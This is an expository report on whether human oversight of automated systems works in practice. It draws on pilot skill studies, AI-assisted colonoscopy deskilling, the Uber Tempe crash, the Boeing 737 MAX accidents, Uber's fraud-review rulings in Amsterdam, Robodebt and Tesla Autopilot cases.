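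Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined the effect of the Kentucky recommendation itself. It compared cases that came with a lenient recommendation to cases that did not, and found that the recommendation made lenient decisions considerably more common in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to the fact that judges who follow a recommendation have some protection from blame if the defendant commits a crime. If so, judges may follow a recommendation without trusting the score more. A direct test of Kentucky's law would have required randomly chosen judges to give reasons for departing from the recommendation and let the others depart without explanation.

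### Pilots who fly by hand

Pilots who rely on an autopilot get less practice at flying by hand, which they may have to do in an emergency. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, after finding an increase in errors by pilots flying by hand. It encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and to let pilots fly manually in suitable conditions, such as when the workload was low. The FAA repeated and expanded this advice in 2017 and 2022.

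The advice in the FAA's 2013 alert reserves some work for people, but airlines don't have to follow it, so it is weaker than a task restriction. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA had not determined how often airline pilots flew by hand and lacked a good process for assessing their skill at it. Without this information, the agency could not tell whether the alert had changed anything.

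Research on pilots suggests that practice matters, but so does the type of practice. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Recent practice and training predicted their precision better than total flying experience did. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, tended to do worse than short-haul pilots. But airlines don't assign pilots to routes at random, and long-haul pilots also differ in age and in the aircraft they fly.

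In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse at these tasks.

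Ten minutes of steering by hand with the map display on therefore gives a pilot practice in the skill that seems to last, but not in the one that seems to fade. An overseer needs the latter most, because pilots have to notice that the automation is wrong before their steering can help. An airline could measure the guidance's effect by randomly assigning pilots to different amounts and kinds of manual flying, then testing them all on the same simulated failures a year later.

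### Endoscopists after a few months with AI

Doctors may lose some of their unassisted performance much faster. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The system marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The study measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in examinations without AI.

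The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted when the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

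Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but causes other than deskilling are possible. After AI arrived, the doctors also carried out 734 examinations with it, which raised the total from 795 to 1,382, so they may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record.

The examinations with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than without AI a few months earlier, although trials generally find that this kind of AI raises detection. Either the doctors' skills had declined too much for the AI to make up for it, or a change in the patients or the workload had lowered detection in both kinds of examination. The study had no comparison with similar clinics that had not yet introduced AI, which would have shown whether detection was falling there too.

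If the decline was real, it is evidence against the idea that reserving some work for people will preserve their skill. These doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI, a far larger share than most employers would choose to reserve, but their unassisted results fell. That share is below the minimum of 83% to 95% in the examples from *The Institutional Window*, although those figures came from assumed speeds of learning and forgetting.

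The doctors may have searched less carefully when the system was off because they had become used to waiting for it to mark the growths. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. If habit is the cause, setting aside more unassisted examinations might help less than giving doctors feedback on what they missed, or having them search each section of the bowel before the marks appear.

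An overseer also needs to catch the system's mistakes, not only detect growths unassisted. A doctor could find fewer adenomas alone and still be good at dismissing the system's false marks, or find many alone and accept every mark without thinking. To test whether reserved work protects oversight, a hospital group could randomly assign some doctors to one AI-free day a week and let the others use AI all the time. Every few months, both groups would review the same recordings, some without AI and some with errors planted in its output. The hospitals could then see whether the AI-free day kept doctors better at finding growths or at catching the system's mistakes.

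## Accident investigations, court cases and enforcement

Field studies seldom show what an overseer was doing in the seconds before a particular mistake. Accident investigators can often reconstruct this from recordings, and courts and regulators can press a company to produce its records or explain why it has none.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A trained operator was in the driver's seat.

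Arizona required very little of companies that tested automated cars. Under a 2015 executive order, someone inside or outside the car had to direct its movement if necessary, but companies did not have to apply for permission to test. Uber itself set most of its operators' duties. They had to watch the road, keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency.

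According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it never recognized her as crossing the road. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed the software to wait one second at that point, in case the alarm was false, and then not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

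Uber relied on the operator to make up for all of this, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, including about five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, which is inadequate monitoring of a system that rarely fails. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor.

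The operator knew what the car might miss. She had completed a three-week course that covered the system's limits and included practice with dummies that simulated jaywalking pedestrians, and she had driven the route 73 times with the software in control. She still didn't watch the road, so an awareness duty would probably not have saved Herzberg, though one crash can't show that training is useless.

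Monitoring the operator might have helped. A camera filmed her throughout the trip, but Uber's supervisors rarely looked at such footage, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever checked hers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Managers usually checked the video only after someone reported a possible violation, so the true number of operators who broke the ban could have been much higher.

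Uber had also removed a safeguard about five months before the crash. Its cars had carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to record events. After the tablet made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A second operator would presumably have noticed that a television show was playing.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it brought back the second operator. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. UN Regulation 171 now requires similar monitoring in driver assistance systems. The NTSB recommended that Arizona make companies apply for permission to test, explain how they would deal with inattentive operators, and wait for experts to evaluate the plan, a process that would examine the car and its operator together.

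Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The blame fell on the person closest to the accident, as Elish's work would predict. Some of it was fair, because the operator had a clear view of the road and enough time to act. But the managers who had disabled one safeguard, removed another and not reviewed the camera footage faced no criminal penalty.

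### Four seconds in the Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike Uber's operator, who was not doing her job, the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners were trying hard to do theirs. But the aircraft's certification relied on an unrealistic assumption about what pilots could do.

The FAA must certify a type of airliner before airlines can fly it. The manufacturer has to show that failures are acceptably rare or harmless, and it may take the pilots' response into account. Boeing's 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. Boeing assumed that if MCAS did this when it should not, pilots would recognise the movement and begin to correct it within about four seconds. That assumption helped justify a design in which one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS.

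US investigators reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, but hadn't simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In a real failure, the same bad sensor would also set off other warnings. Congressional investigators later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had considered the result catastrophic.

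As Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the captain's control column began to shake, falsely warning of a stall. The crew also had conflicting readings of speed and altitude. MCAS, an automated flight control system, then repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual, so the pilots had no way of knowing what was pushing the nose down.

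After that accident, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which involves cutting power to its electric motor. The reminder helped the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 choose this step in March 2019, but by the time they took it, the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

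Boeing in effect assumed a high value for *d*, the share of the machine's errors that people correct, and measured it under conditions that were too easy. A provider of hiring software could make the same mistake by testing its customers' staff on obvious errors in a quiet room.

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once each time they indicate a problem, and never overpower a pilot pulling on the column. These changes made the aircraft depend less on a quick response from pilots, who also had to train in a simulator. A month later, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical new design feature to the manufacturer's staff, it must also validate the assumptions about human behaviour behind that feature, such as how quickly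 pilots will respond.

### The Kraków team

Courts rarely have video of the person who was supposed to review a decision. In Amsterdam, judges had to rely on Uber's account of its own staff to decide whether the company's reviewers were doing anything useful.

Uber closed the accounts of several drivers after concluding that they had committed fraud. It said the closures were final, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati. The drivers argued that software had decided to close the accounts, which would bring the closures under Article 22 of the GDPR and entitle the drivers to an explanation.

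Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that a specialised team then investigated. Two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. In 2021 the district court accepted that this was meaningful human intervention, but it had not examined how the team worked. Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side doesn't contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description of the process (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

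The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely and ruled for the drivers on 4 April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber claimed that staff in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but it did not show that their work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nobody from Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after a temporary block and used the conversations to decide whether to close their accounts.

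The court asked what the two people in Kraków actually did, even though a rule that two people must agree sounds strict. The AI Act will require something similar for biometric matches. The court did not find that the software's fraud signals were wrong, and some of the drivers may have cheated, so the ruling doesn't establish that the two people relied too much on the software.

On the same day, the court ruled on two related cases, one against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Ola's drivers wanted information about how it allocated rides, its fraud probability scores and its "earning profile" of each driver, and the court had to decide whether these significantly affected the drivers (WageIndicator). Across the three cases, it treated several processes as automated decisions, including allocating rides and calculating fraud scores.

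The drivers won most of the information they had asked for. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a note on the three rulings, explains that the companies had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weights in general terms. The disclosure had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons. The companies could withhold some details as trade secrets, but not everything.

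The Amsterdam court limited the right to an explanation to decisions made solely by automated means. Metikoš objects that people also need an explanation when a human makes the final decision with crucial help from an algorithm, and notes that Austria's data protection authority granted one in such a case in 2020. Under the court's reading, a company that can prove meaningful human review avoids both the prohibition on solely automated decisions and the duty to explain.

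The drivers did not get their information immediately after winning the case. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying with the ruling (Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*).

### Decisions with no reviewer at all

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after finding that it had made fully automated decisions about drivers and had not told them enough about this. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

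Uber's systems had blocked drivers temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and temporarily or permanently when customers' ratings were too low. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the investigation, cites a "complete absence of human intervention". The fine therefore shows that a regulator will punish a company severely for having no reviewer. It gives little guidance on how much review is enough, because the authority was not judging the adequacy of reviewers' work.

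Uber disputes part of the finding. It says it never automated permanent deactivations and that its temporary suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions*, a news story carried by Formosa Deportiva. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and suspensions for suspected fraud.

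The authority's draft guidance from March 2025 states that reviewers must have real power to overrule an algorithm and must use it when necessary, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The authority also published a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know that they had a right to human intervention. A company that reviews decisions only on request will receive few requests from those people.

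### Robodebt and the burden of correction

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed human checks and left the public to find the mistakes. Social security benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and the government may recover an overpayment only if the person owes it. Before the scheme, officials investigated differences between the income people reported and the income in their tax records, often by asking employers for payslips.

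From 2015 the government largely stopped doing this. It took the tax office's figure for a person's annual income, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and treated any difference from the reported income as a possible overpayment. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, when they had no income. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden 13 fortnights of earnings.

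The government wrote to people asking them to explain the difference, eventually through a website. If they didn't reply or couldn't find payslips from years earlier, it calculated a debt from the averaged figure. By the time it abandoned this method in November 2019, it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

In July 2023, a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Departmental lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income this way did not comply with the law. The commission criticised the government for making people disprove debts it had never properly established, a task that was especially hard for those who were ill, poor or unable to use the website.

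Some people appealed successfully. From 2017, tribunal members repeatedly found that averaging could not prove a debt. The department could have appealed these decisions, which would have led to a more public hearing. Instead, it generally accepted them in the individual cases and kept using averages for everyone else. A legislature could address this by requiring an agency to re-examine all similar decisions once a tribunal rejects its method.

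The commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in government. Agencies would have to explain in plain language how they use automation, offer a clear route to review, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems. An auditor with a few hundred payslips could have found the error in averaging within weeks, long before most of the letters went out.

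### A verdict against Tesla

Drivers are supposed to supervise Tesla's Autopilot, but a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver did not. In April 2019, the driver of a Model S in Key Largo was using Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The car went straight through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

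Tesla argued that the driver was solely to blame. The victims' lawyers said that Tesla had oversold Autopilot, let people use it on roads it wasn't designed for, and done too little to keep drivers attentive. In August 2025 the federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla.

The jury set compensation at $129 million. It found Tesla a third at fault, which made the company's share about $43 million, but it also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The company therefore owed about $243 million, or 74% of the total. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal, and appeal courts often reduce large punitive awards.

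The jury's percentages are a judgement about responsibility and do not measure how much Autopilot raised the risk of a crash. The verdict shows that a warning to stay attentive will not always protect a manufacturer that could have foreseen drivers ignoring it. It also leaves drivers with plenty of reason to watch the road. A rule that moved all liability to Tesla would have given the company a stronger reason to improve its safeguards, but drivers a weaker reason to pay attention.

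### California and the name Autopilot

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading customers by marketing systems as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", since neither could drive the car without supervision. The NTSB had already written in its Tempe report that names such as Autopilot can add to public confusion about how automated a car is.

An administrative judge agreed with the department that Tesla's advertising had been false and proposed suspending the company's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the department adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any suspension took effect. Tesla had already added the word "Supervised" to the name Full Self-Driving, and it stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. In February 2026 the department announced that it would not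 suspend the licences. Tesla went to court to overturn the finding.

The threat of losing sales in a large market led to the name change within a few months, after more than three years of proceedings. It's less certain that the new name changed any driver's behaviour. The insurers' survey on system names suggests that new buyers will be less likely to think they can take their hands off the wheel, but existing owners already have experience of the system. To find out, researchers could film people who bought the same model shortly before and shortly after the change and compare how long each group looks away from the road.

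### Evidence of token review

A company's description of its review process is weak evidence that the process works. Uber's account of its fraud team satisfied one court but not a second, mainly because the drivers challenged it in the second case. People's accounts of their own attention can be just as unreliable. The operator in Tempe told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no such activity.

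Records of individual decisions are more convincing. Suppose Uber had shown that its team investigated 1,000 fraud signals, contacted 600 drivers and cleared 300 of them, with the reasons on file. The drivers would have struggled to call the human review symbolic. If the team had cleared nobody, the court could have asked whether the reviewers ever looked beyond the signal or contacted a driver for an explanation. Without such records, a company can't easily defend its reviewers, even if they are good.

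Courts and investigators mostly see the errors that reviewers miss. One bank's software might make 1,000 wrong refusals a year, of which its clerks correct 950, while another's makes 100, of which its clerks correct 50. Each bank would leave 50 people with a reason to sue, although the first bank's clerks catch 95% of the errors and the second bank's clerks catch only half.

Successful interventions can go unnoticed. The day before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they cut off power to the stabiliser and landed safely. They did not fully record what had happened, so the next crew didn't know how they had solved the problem. Few people outside the airline would have heard of the earlier flight if the aircraft had not crashed the next morning.

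Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and controllers about incidents that could have become accidents, including those in which somebody caught the problem in time. This large collection partly makes up for the absence of such cases from accident investigations, but because reporting is voluntary, it can't show what share of problems people catch.
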